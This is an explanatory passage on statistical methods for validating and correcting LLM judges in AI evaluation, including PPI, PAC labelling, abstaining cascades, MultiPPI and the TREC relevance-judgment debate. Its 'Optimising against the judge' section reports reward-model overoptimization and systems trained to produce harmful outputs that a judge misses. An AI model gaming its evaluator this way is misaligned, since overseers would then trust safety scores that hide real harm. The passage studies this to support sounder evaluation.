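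The old human labels can lose their value in two ways. A new model may have seen them in training, in which case it will look better on the gold set than elsewhere. And if the evaluator's definition of harm has changed, people must relabel the responses.

### When the incoming items change

Launching a product in a new country, or sudden public interest in a medical topic, can change what users ask even if the judge and the evaluated system stay the same. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still works if the only change is that harmful responses become more common, but not if the new responses are harder to judge.

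Suppose the judge in the constructed example flags 12% of next month's responses, up from 9%. With the old error rates, the estimated harmful rate rises from 6.3% to 10.3%. But the judge would also flag 12% if the harmful rate stayed at 6.3% and specificity fell from 95.8% to 92.6%. No number of additional automated labels could distinguish the two cases. People probably could by reading 100 randomly chosen flagged responses, because about 69 would be harmful in the first case and only 42 in the second.

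As in the original check, the evaluator also has to read some of the responses that the judge passed. If the judge started missing 60% of harmful responses instead of 20%, the flagged rate would drop by two or more percentage points, and the system would appear safer than before.

### What the judge's own labels cannot reveal

Xu and colleagues prove that a common type of bias in pairwise comparisons cannot be estimated from a judge's labels alone, so new human labels are still needed.

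They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into scores. Each answer has a quality, and its chance of winning depends on how far its quality exceeds its opponent's. Since many judges prefer elaborate answers, a natural remedy is to add a bonus for elaboration to the model and estimate its size from the comparisons. The score that decides a comparison is then:

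Apparent quality = true quality + bonus × elaboration

Here elaboration is one for an elaborate answer and zero for a terse one. If the bonus falls by some amount and the true quality of every elaborate answer rises by the same amount, all the apparent qualities and predicted wins and losses stay the same. The comparisons therefore fit equally well whether the judge is biased towards elaborate answers or those answers are better.

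Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real judgments. Changing the bonus did not measurably change how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Statistical software still returns a number because the method assumes beforehand that true quality is unrelated to elaboration, and the supposedly corrected ranking depends on that assumption. An evaluator can, however, estimate a judge's preference for the first or second position from its labels alone, by showing it the same pair in both orders.

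The correction works well when its assumption, that elaboration is unrelated to quality, is true. In an experiment built to meet this condition, judges had to find the five fully correct answers among 30. The correction helped five cheap, biased but competent judges find between 1 and 1.6 more of these answers, but made no difference for the strongest judges. In simulations, it became harmful once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. It also made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar.

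The paper offers two remedies. An evaluator can collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten labels, this rule never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 decisions, although Xu and colleagues say their sample can only rule out error rates above 6%. The evaluator can also present the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Since both versions have the same true quality, any difference in how often they win measures the bonus. This requires control over how the answers are written, which evaluators of finished responses rarely have, and the rewriting must leave the substance unchanged.

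### Relevance judgments at TREC

Researchers who evaluate search engines have debated these questions in unusual detail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, an annual evaluation in which teams submit ranked lists of documents for a set of queries and NIST's assessors decide which documents are relevant. The 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from retrieved documents, tested whether an automated judge could replace the assessors.

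*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared how an LLM judge and human assessors ranked 77 submissions from 19 teams on 27 queries. The judge was UMBRELA, an open-source copy of a method developed at Microsoft's Bing, running on GPT-4o. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the main measure of ranking quality, tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about one pair in 18.

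UMBRELA graded more leniently than the assessors. For example, it gave the top grade to 384 passages that they placed one grade lower, while both gave the top grade to only 263. This had little effect on how systems ranked. Showing assessors UMBRELA's labels, or first removing the passages it had rejected, did not bring the manual and automatic rankings noticeably closer. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues concluded that automatic judgments could replace manual ones for ranking systems in evaluations of this kind.

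*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) objects first that the high correlation came partly from weak systems that any method would rank low. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two methods disagreed about the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs. Researchers who claim an advance have to beat the top systems, so they need the ranking to be reliable there.

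That objection is weaker than it looks, because any two methods, including two groups of human assessors, will disagree more often about systems that are nearly equal. Nobody had a second group of assessors label the same queries, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.51. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement may be noise, given only 27 queries.

Their other objection was that developers could build the judge into the systems it evaluates. A team that included Clarke's university submitted a system to demonstrate this. The system pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt different from UMBRELA's, and ranked them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences. It placed 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors, so it gained an advantage without using the judge's exact prompt.

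Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did something similar. They re-sorted every submission by UMBRELA's own labels and compared the two rankings again.

| Systems compared | Tau, original submissions | Tau, after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

After the re-sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 according to UMBRELA, but between 0.68 and 0.72 according to the assessors. The re-sorting also improved the submissions by human standards, so developers have a legitimate reason to do it. The simulation is extreme because every system used the same labels that were later used to grade it, and the correlation of −0.40 is based on only ten pairs of systems.

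Although Soboroff worked on the UMBRELA study, his *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues more generally that retrieving documents and judging them are the same task, because both require predicting whether a document is relevant. If a judge's predictions count as the truth, a better system loses points wherever it disagrees with the judge, as Dorner and colleagues found when a weaker model judged stronger ones. The judge therefore limits the performance an evaluation can measure, and a new model that surpasses the judge will score below it.

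Soboroff accepts that human labels set a ceiling too. He makes an exception for a judge that has information the evaluated systems lack, for instance because its developers trained it on human labels for the same queries. Judge labels set the ceiling when an evaluator treats them as the truth. If the evaluator uses them only to make an estimate from human labels more precise, the human labels set the ceiling.

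The organisers kept human assessors the following year, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. They replaced short queries with longer descriptions of what a user wants to know, changed the relevance scale from four grades to five, and used several language models together as the judge. They also made relevance judgment a task that teams could enter. The assessors had time for only 22 of the 105 queries, which shows why the organisers want an automatic judge.

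The two sides were mostly answering different questions. The 2024 study is good evidence that a judge can rank systems built without it. The objections are about systems built later by people who know the judge, and the original correlation is not evidence about those.

### Optimising against the judge

Developers of language models met this problem earlier because they train their models with a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller models. Its score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and later fell. The large model was only a stand-in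 for people, but it let the researchers measure the true objective as often as they liked.

In the constructed example, suppose the developer regenerates each response until the judge passes it, and every prompt has the same risk of a harmful response. Only 1.1% of passed responses are harmful, so the harmful rate really does fall, from 5% to 1.1%. But the judge's old error rates no longer apply. It now flags nothing, and its sensitivity on the new responses is zero because the remaining harmful responses are all ones it misses. Applying the old error rates to a flagged rate of zero gives an estimated harmful rate of −5.6%.

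Here the share of passed responses that are harmful stays at 1.1% because the developer only filtered the system's usual output. If the developer instead trains the system against the judge, the system can learn to produce more of a kind of harmful response that the judge rarely catches. That share can then grow while the flagged rate stays near zero.

More recent evaluations of search systems at TREC show both effects. Using a language model to re-sort results improved them by human standards, but raised the judge's scores much more. Clarke and Dietz expect the correlation between automatic and human rankings to weaken as developers adopt such methods and train on automatically generated labels. A team can also optimise against the judge without intending to, though more slowly, by trying many versions of its system and keeping whichever the judge scores highest.

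Keeping the judge secret is a weak defence, as the system that ranked 5th and 28th shows. Using one judge during development and another for the final evaluation is safer, although judges built on similar models may share errors. Measuring how much of the improvement is real requires human labels on responses produced after the optimisation.

### Fitting the judge to the gold set

Evaluators can make a similar mistake by testing one prompt after another on the same gold items. This can get a judge approved by luck, as explained earlier, and can also make the bias correction inaccurate. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each with a true bias of three percentage points, and keeps the one with the smallest measured bias. With 500 gold items, the measured bias varies by about one point by chance. If the 20 results were independent, the smallest would be about 1.2 points on average. Correcting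 by that amount would leave 1.8 points of bias in the estimate, and the confidence interval would not reflect this. The effect would again be smaller if the prompts made some of the same mistakes.

The remedy is to split the gold set at random before anyone writes a prompt. The evaluator uses one part, the tuning set, as often as necessary, and any examples in the prompt come from it. The evaluator uses the other part, the certification set, to measure the finished judge's errors and calculate the correction. Splitting 500 items into 200 for tuning and 300 for certification raises the standard error of the measured bias from 1.0 to about 1.3 points, but it keeps tuning from distorting the measurement.

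A certification set can't be reused once its labels have shaped the evaluation. If the judge fails and the evaluator rewrites its prompt in response, those 300 items belong in the tuning set, and the next version needs new ones. In Soboroff's exception, a judge trained on human labels may have information that the systems it evaluates lack, but those labels can't also measure its accuracy. Likewise, the few trusted labels that Xu and colleagues use to decide whether to apply a correction can't then serve as an independent test of the result.

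### When to check again

The evaluator needs to do a new check before reporting anything when the evaluated system, the judge or prompt, or the definition of the measured property changes, or when there is any sign that developers have used the judge in building the system. For a new judge or prompt, rerunning the judge on the certification set is enough if the items still represent the tier. The other cases require new human labels.

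Other changes are unannounced, so the evaluator also needs routine checks. According to Balog and colleagues, Bing has used language models for relevance labels since late 2022 and regularly checks them against labels from trained assessors. A low-effort check is to watch the share of responses the judge flags in each language, topic or product, and to investigate when it shifts by more than chance would explain. This will miss changes that cancel out, such as a fall in harmful responses alongside a rise in false alarms.

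People can cover that gap slowly by labelling a small random sample of new responses every week. In the constructed example, 50 responses a week would contain about two false alarms, or nearly five if specificity dropped from 95.8% to 90%. An evaluator who investigated whenever a week had six or more would do so needlessly in about 1.5% of normal weeks and would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing the drop in any given week. Pooling four weeks and investigating at 15 or more false alarms would detect the drop about 85% of the time, with a similar risk of a needless investigation.

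Sensitivity takes longer to estimate, because a weekly sample of 50 responses contains only two or three harmful ones. Ten weeks of labels would provide about 25, as many as the original gold set had. If the judge is likely to change more often than every ten weeks, the evaluator needs a larger weekly sample or has to check more of the responses the judge flags, with weights to correct for the unequal selection. As new labels arrive, the evaluator can drop the oldest ones from the correction. Keeping them makes the interval narrower, but they should be pooled with the new ones only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

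## Deciding which tier labels which item

Correcting an average doesn't change the individual labels, so about 5% of the judge's 100,000 labels in the constructed example are still wrong. An evaluator who wants to delete the flagged responses, train a model on the labels or publish the dataset needs the labels themselves to be mostly correct. Experts must then replace some of the judge's labels, and the evaluator must decide which ones.

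### Probably approximately correct labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to decide, which they call PAC labelling. The evaluator chooses a tolerated share of wrong labels, ε, and a tolerated risk of exceeding it, α. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The judge labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the items, the audit.
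3. For each possible cut-off, the evaluator uses the audit to calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of all items that the judge got wrong with an uncertainty at or below that cut-off.
4. The evaluator finds the lowest cut-off at which this bound exceeds ε.
5. Experts label every item whose uncertainty is at or above that cut-off. The judge's labels stand for the rest.

Suppose the evaluator in the constructed example wants 95% confidence that at most 2% of the labels are wrong, and experts audit 1,000 responses. For simplicity, the judge outputs only four levels of uncertainty.

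| Uncertainty | Share of the tier | Judge errors in the audit | Errors at this level or below | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 40% | 2 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Low | 30% | 5 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Medium | 15% | 8 | 15 | 2.3% |
| High | 15% | 35 | 50 | 6.3% |

The bound first exceeds 2% at medium uncertainty, so experts label the 30,000 responses with medium or high uncertainty. The measured share of errors up to the medium level was only 1.5%, but 1,000 audited items are too few to rule out a true share above 2%. If experts had audited 3,000 items and found errors at the same rates, the bound would have been 1.9%, and they would have had to label only the 15,000 most uncertain responses. A larger audit can therefore save experts several times as much labeling as it adds.

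With a valid upper bound, the procedure keeps the share of errors within ε with probability at least 1 − α. An evaluator who knew all of the judge's mistakes could find the true cut-off, which is the lowest uncertainty at which the share of mistakes exceeds ε. Any cut-off at or below the true one keeps the errors within ε, because lowering the cut-off only replaces more of the judge's labels. The procedure can therefore fail only by choosing a cut-off that is too high, which requires the upper bound at the true cut-off to be ε or less when the actual share there is more than ε. With a valid bound, the probability of this is at most α. The evaluator doesn't have to correct for testing thousands of cut-offs, because the proof needs the bound to hold only at the true cut-off.

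The guarantee needs no assumptions about the judge or its uncertainty scores, because the items are fixed and the only randomness is in the audit. If the scores are poor, experts have to label more items, but the limit on errors still holds. The procedure treats the expert labels as correct, so it does not correct any mistakes in them.

### What the guarantee costs and covers

Candès and colleagues tested PAC labelling, allowing at most 5% of labels to be wrong. GPT-4o labelled the texts and output its confidence, and an older image classifier labelled the ImageNet photographs. The table compares PAC labelling with a simpler rule that sends experts every item with an uncertainty of at least 10%.

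| Dataset | Wrong labels, judge alone | Expert labels saved, PAC | Expert labels saved, fixed rule | Wrong labels, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 3.2% |

PAC labelling kept errors below 5% in at least 95% of 1,000 runs on each dataset. The fixed rule exceeded the 5% limit on two datasets. On the other two it stayed within the limit and saved slightly more labels, but an evaluator couldn't have known that without an audit.

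On the three text datasets, experts still had to label more than 70% of the items. A better judge than GPT-4o would reduce that share, but the number of expert labels would still grow with the dataset. In the example above, a tier of one million responses would need 300,000 expert labels. PAC labelling therefore can't use a gold set of fixed size to validate a tier that keeps growing.

Good uncertainty scores matter as much as good labels. If a judge is overconfident on one kind of item and underconfident on another, experts waste effort on the second kind. Adjusting GPT-4o's uncertainty scores by the political leaning of the news outlet raised the saving on the political-bias articles from 13.7% to 16.7%.

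Candès and colleagues also trained a router, a model that learns from fully labelled examples which judge to use for each item. On the same articles, PAC labelling saved 14% of the expert labels with GPT-4o alone, 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, and about 42% when the router chose between them. The router is trained to minimise the number of expert labels rather than to pick the more accurate judge, because a judge that was always right but always reported high uncertainty would send every item to the experts. The comparison overstates the benefit of routing alone, since the researchers also trained a new uncertainty score for the router, while the single judges relied on their stated confidence.

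PAC labelling limits the share of wrong labels but does not identify which labels are wrong. In the example, up to 2,000 labels may be wrong, all of them among the 70,000 that the judge supplied. If all 2,000 were harmful responses that the judge missed, they would make up more than a third of the harmful responses in the tier. The errors could also all be in one language or on one topic. A limit of 2% is therefore too loose when the label of interest covers only 5 or 6% of the items, and a stricter limit requires more expert labels.

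PAC labelling is also an inefficient way to estimate an average. With up to 2% of labels wrong, the dataset's average could be off by two percentage points, even after experts had labelled more than 30,000 responses. PPI++ had a margin of error of 1.5 points with only 500 expert-labelled responses.

### Letting the judge abstain

An evaluator without the budget for many expert labels can accept the judge's verdict only where it is likely to be right, and leave the rest unlabelled. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) applies this idea to judges that choose the better of two responses. A cheap model judges each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model judges the pair, and so on up to the strongest, which abstains if its confidence is also too low.

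The evaluator sets the thresholds with a small calibration set of human preferences. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and calculates an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on the pairs that pass. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the tolerated disagreement. With high probability over the choice of calibration set, the accepted verdicts on new pairs of the same kind will then agree with humans at least as often as the chosen rate.

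The usual measures of the models' confidence were too high. The paper replaces them with *simulated annotators*. The judge answers several times, each time after seeing examples labelled by a different person, and its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this lowered the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 percentage points to 9.5. But using examples with random labels lowered it to 11.3, so most of the improvement there came from asking repeatedly with different prompts rather than from imitating real people.

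The cascade for summaries of online posts used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. With a target of 90% agreement, it judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it judged every pair. Setting the threshold by GPT-4-turbo's measured agreement, without the upper bound, covered only slightly more pairs (57.7%) but met the target less than half the time. The share of pairs judged fell from 96% with a target of 70% agreement to 29% with a target of 95%.

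PAC labelling limits errors in the whole dataset because experts label everything the judge doesn't. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* covers only the pairs on which some judge gave a verdict. This makes the method risky for comparing systems, even if the judges agree with humans on every pair they decide, because they may abstain more often on one system's responses than on another's.

| | System A | System B |
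|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judge decides | 500 | 800 |
| Win rate on those pairs | 80% | 70% |
| Pairs on which it abstains | 500 | 200 |
| Human win rate on those pairs | 40% | 20% |
| True win rate | 60% | 60% |

The systems are equally good, but A appears to be ten points better. The paper reports that abstentions closely follow how subjective people find a comparison. This is sensible behaviour for a judge, but the missing pairs are therefore not a random sample, and a system whose responses are often close to the baseline's will have more missing pairs.

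The agreement rate can also differ between systems. If both are equally common in the calibration set, an overall rate of 90% could be the average of 96% for one and 84% for the other. An evaluator should therefore report each system's share of abstentions and have people judge a random sample of the abstained pairs from each. Weighting those judgments by the share of abstentions restores the correct 60% for both systems, apart from sampling error.

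### Errors along a chain of tiers

If a strong judge is too expensive to run on millions of items, the evaluator can add a cheaper judge as a third tier. Experts then label a few hundred items, the strong judge labels thousands, and the cheap judge labels the rest. Checking the cheap judge only against the strong one requires no human labels, but each such step ties the labels less closely to the experts' judgments.

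If the strong judge agrees with the experts on 95% of items and the cheap judge agrees with the strong one on 95%, the cheap judge is certain to agree with the experts on only 90%. With yes-or-no labels, two mistakes on the same item cancel out, so the cheap judge's disagreement with the experts is:

5% + 5% − 2 × share of items on which both steps go wrong

With two steps at 95% agreement each, overall agreement is 90% if the mistakes never coincide, 90.5% if they are independent, and 100% if they always coincide. You can't tell from the two agreement rates alone which case applies. With four such steps, the guaranteed agreement falls to 80%. These figures assume that the evaluator measured every step on the same mix of items.

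The biases of successive tiers add exactly. If the strong judge scores items three points higher on average than the experts do, and the cheap judge scores them three points higher than the strong judge does, the cheap judge's average is six points too high. An evaluator who compared the cheap judge only with the strong judge would measure a bias of three points.

The evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by also running the cheap judge on the expert-labelled items. This costs almost nothing and directly measures the judge's agreement with the experts. The intermediate tier can still make a corrected average more precise.

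### Correcting each tier by the one above

Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a cascade estimator that extends PPI to several tiers. With 500 expert labels, 10,000 labels from a strong judge and one million from a cheap judge, its simplest form is:

Cascade estimate = cheap average on the million + (strong average − cheap average on the 10,000) + (expert average − strong average on the 500)

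As in PPI, the judges' biases cancel in expectation if all three sets are random samples from the same population. If the samples are also separate, the variance is the sum of three terms:

Var(expert − strong) / 500 + Var(strong − cheap) / 10,000 + Var(cheap) / 1,000,000

Suppose experts would find 5% of responses harmful, and the strong judge is wrong on 1% of responses, split evenly between false alarms and misses. The cheap judge is the one from the constructed example, and it disagrees with the strong judge as often as it disagrees with the experts.

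| Term | Variance per item | Items | Standard error from this term, in points | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert − strong | 0.0100 | 500 | 0.45 | 80% |
| Strong − cheap | 0.0491 | 10,000 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Cheap | 0.0736 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| Total | | | 0.50 | 100% |

The number of expert labels fixes the first term. Unlimited labels from both judges would lower the standard error only from 0.50 points to 0.45, while another 500 expert labels would lower it to 0.39. The gold set therefore limits the precision of a cascade too, but a strong judge in the middle makes that limit less severe, because the experts only have to correct the strong judge's rare mistakes. The standard error would be 0.97 points with the 500 expert labels alone, and 0.77 if PPI++ used only the cheap judge.

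As in PPI++, the evaluator can weight each judge by its usefulness. With the best weights, the standard error in this example falls to 0.46 points. A huge bottom tier adds little if the tier above it is already large and much more accurate. Here, leaving out the million bottom-tier labels would raise the standard error only to 0.48, and the evaluator could make up the difference by having the strong judge label 20,000 responses instead of 10,000.

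### Several judges side by side

The evaluator can also correct each judge directly against the gold set and combine the results. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this for several datasets, each labelled by its own model. They weight the gold-only estimate and each corrected estimate, choosing nonnegative weights that sum to one and make the confidence region as small as possible. When estimating a mean with a single source, this amounts to PPI++ with a weight between zero and one.

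Li and colleagues show when several sources improve on one: their combined predictions must track the true labels more closely than a single source's do, without adding too much variation of their own. How much a second judge adds depends on how different its mistakes are. If two judges each have a squared correlation of 0.37 with the human labels, and a correlation of c with each other, their best combination has a squared correlation of:

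2 × 0.37 / (1 + c)

If c is 0.6, this is 0.46, and unlimited labels from both judges multiply the value of the gold set by at most 1.86, compared with 1.59 for one judge. If c is 0.9, the limit is only 1.64. Two versions of the same model are therefore likely to be a poor pair, even if each is a good judge.

The sources may also come from different populations, such as patients at several hospitals. Li and colleagues extend the method to some of these cases by first estimating how each population differs from the target population. This adds assumptions that an evaluator doesn't need when all the judges label random samples of the same responses.

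### Dividing a budget between judges

In a cascade, the evaluator has to decide in advance which judges to compare on which items. Cowen-Breen and colleagues' MultiPPI method uses label prices to make this choice. It considers every permitted combination of labels, such as the strong judge alone or both judges on the same item, and calculates how many items should get each combination and how to weight the results. The resulting estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted average within the budget. The cascade, PPI++ with one judge, and PPI++ with all judges on every item are special cases of MultiPPI.

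The calculation needs only the labels' prices, variances and correlations. If the evaluator knew those exactly, no other method with the same budget could guarantee a lower squared error for all populations that share them. In practice, the evaluator estimates the variances and correlations from the gold set. Errors in these estimates make the allocation less efficient, and reusing the same gold labels for the final estimate introduces a small bias.

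Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI with 250 gold labels and a separate budget for judges. In all three experiments, it had a lower mean squared error than every alternative at every budget they tried.

One experiment on Chatbot Arena estimated how often people preferred Claude 2.1 to GPT-4, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Among the simpler methods, Flash alone was best with small budgets, and both judges together were best with large ones. Pro alone was never best, because its verdicts correlated no better with human votes than Flash's did.

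Gemini 2.5 Pro judged mathematical solutions from ProcessBench, with its reasoning stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words. A longer run also yields the shorter versions' verdicts with little extra computation. MultiPPI relied on the 125-word version when the budget was small and moved to a cascade of versions as the budget grew. Longer reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but did not remove their systematic bias, so even the 500-word version needed the gold labels.

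The third experiment checked biographies of 524 computer scientists against known facts. The judges were copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite that debated each claim, and adding debaters improved accuracy more than adding a second round. The reference labels were majority votes from five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the experiment measured how well MultiPPI recovered that model's answer. Earlier work had found that this labeling method agreed with people more than 95% of the time. If the agreement is 95%, the human answer could differ from the model's by up to five percentage points, and the intervals don't account for that difference.

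With large budgets in this experiment, the 95% intervals contained the reference value about one percentage point less often than they should have. This did not happen with 1,000 gold labels. With ten gold labels, every method's intervals missed the reference value far too often, although MultiPPI still had the lowest squared error.

### When a more expensive judge is worth its price

MultiPPI decides how many items each judge labels without accounting for differences between items. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), which was written with medical AI monitoring in mind, accounts for these differences. Its method predicts how large each judge's error will be on each item and uses these predictions to choose the judges. It then selects items for expert labelling with probability proportional to the predicted error, as in active sampling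 with one judge.

The baseline for comparison was active sampling with a single judge throughout. The first test estimated how often AI-written summaries of laboratory results matched the patients' records. At the budget where a cheap and an expensive judge were equally useful alone, routing between them narrowed the confidence intervals by about 10%. On a dataset of thyroid patients, where two classifiers cost the same but had different strengths, the intervals were 20 to 40% narrower. On claims from hospital reports, they were about 15% narrower with the smallest budgets and no narrower with the largest. In a simulation, choosing the judge at random removed the advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from the predictions about individual items.

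These budgets leave out the labels needed to learn the predictions. For the hospital reports, the researchers used about 3,300 labelled claims to learn them, while the largest budget they tested would have covered at most 500 new labels. This initial labelling may be reasonable if one calibration serves many later rounds of monitoring. But Brawand and colleagues warn that changes in the patients, the models or the users' behaviour would invalidate the predictions.

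They also derive a rough test for whether an expensive judge is worth adding to a cheap one. Suppose the cheap judge costs almost nothing and is reliable on easy items, and the budget is tight. The expensive judge is worth using on the hard items if:

reduction in squared error on hard items > share of hard items × (price of its label / budget per item)

Suppose 30% of responses are hard, a strong judge's label costs $0.02, and the total budget is $5,000, enough for 500 expert labels at $10 each.

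| Responses to evaluate | Budget per response | Reduction in squared error required |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.50 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | $0.05 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | $0.005 | 120% |

With 10,000 responses, almost any improvement justifies using the strong judge. With a million, even a perfect strong judge fails the test, because labelling the 300,000 hard responses would cost $6,000. The evaluator could still have it label a random 10,000 for $200, the price of 20 expert labels. In the cascade example, a middle tier of that size lowered the standard error from 0.77 to 0.46 points. That tier would not have been worth $200 if the strong judge had agreed with the experts no better than the cheap one, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena.
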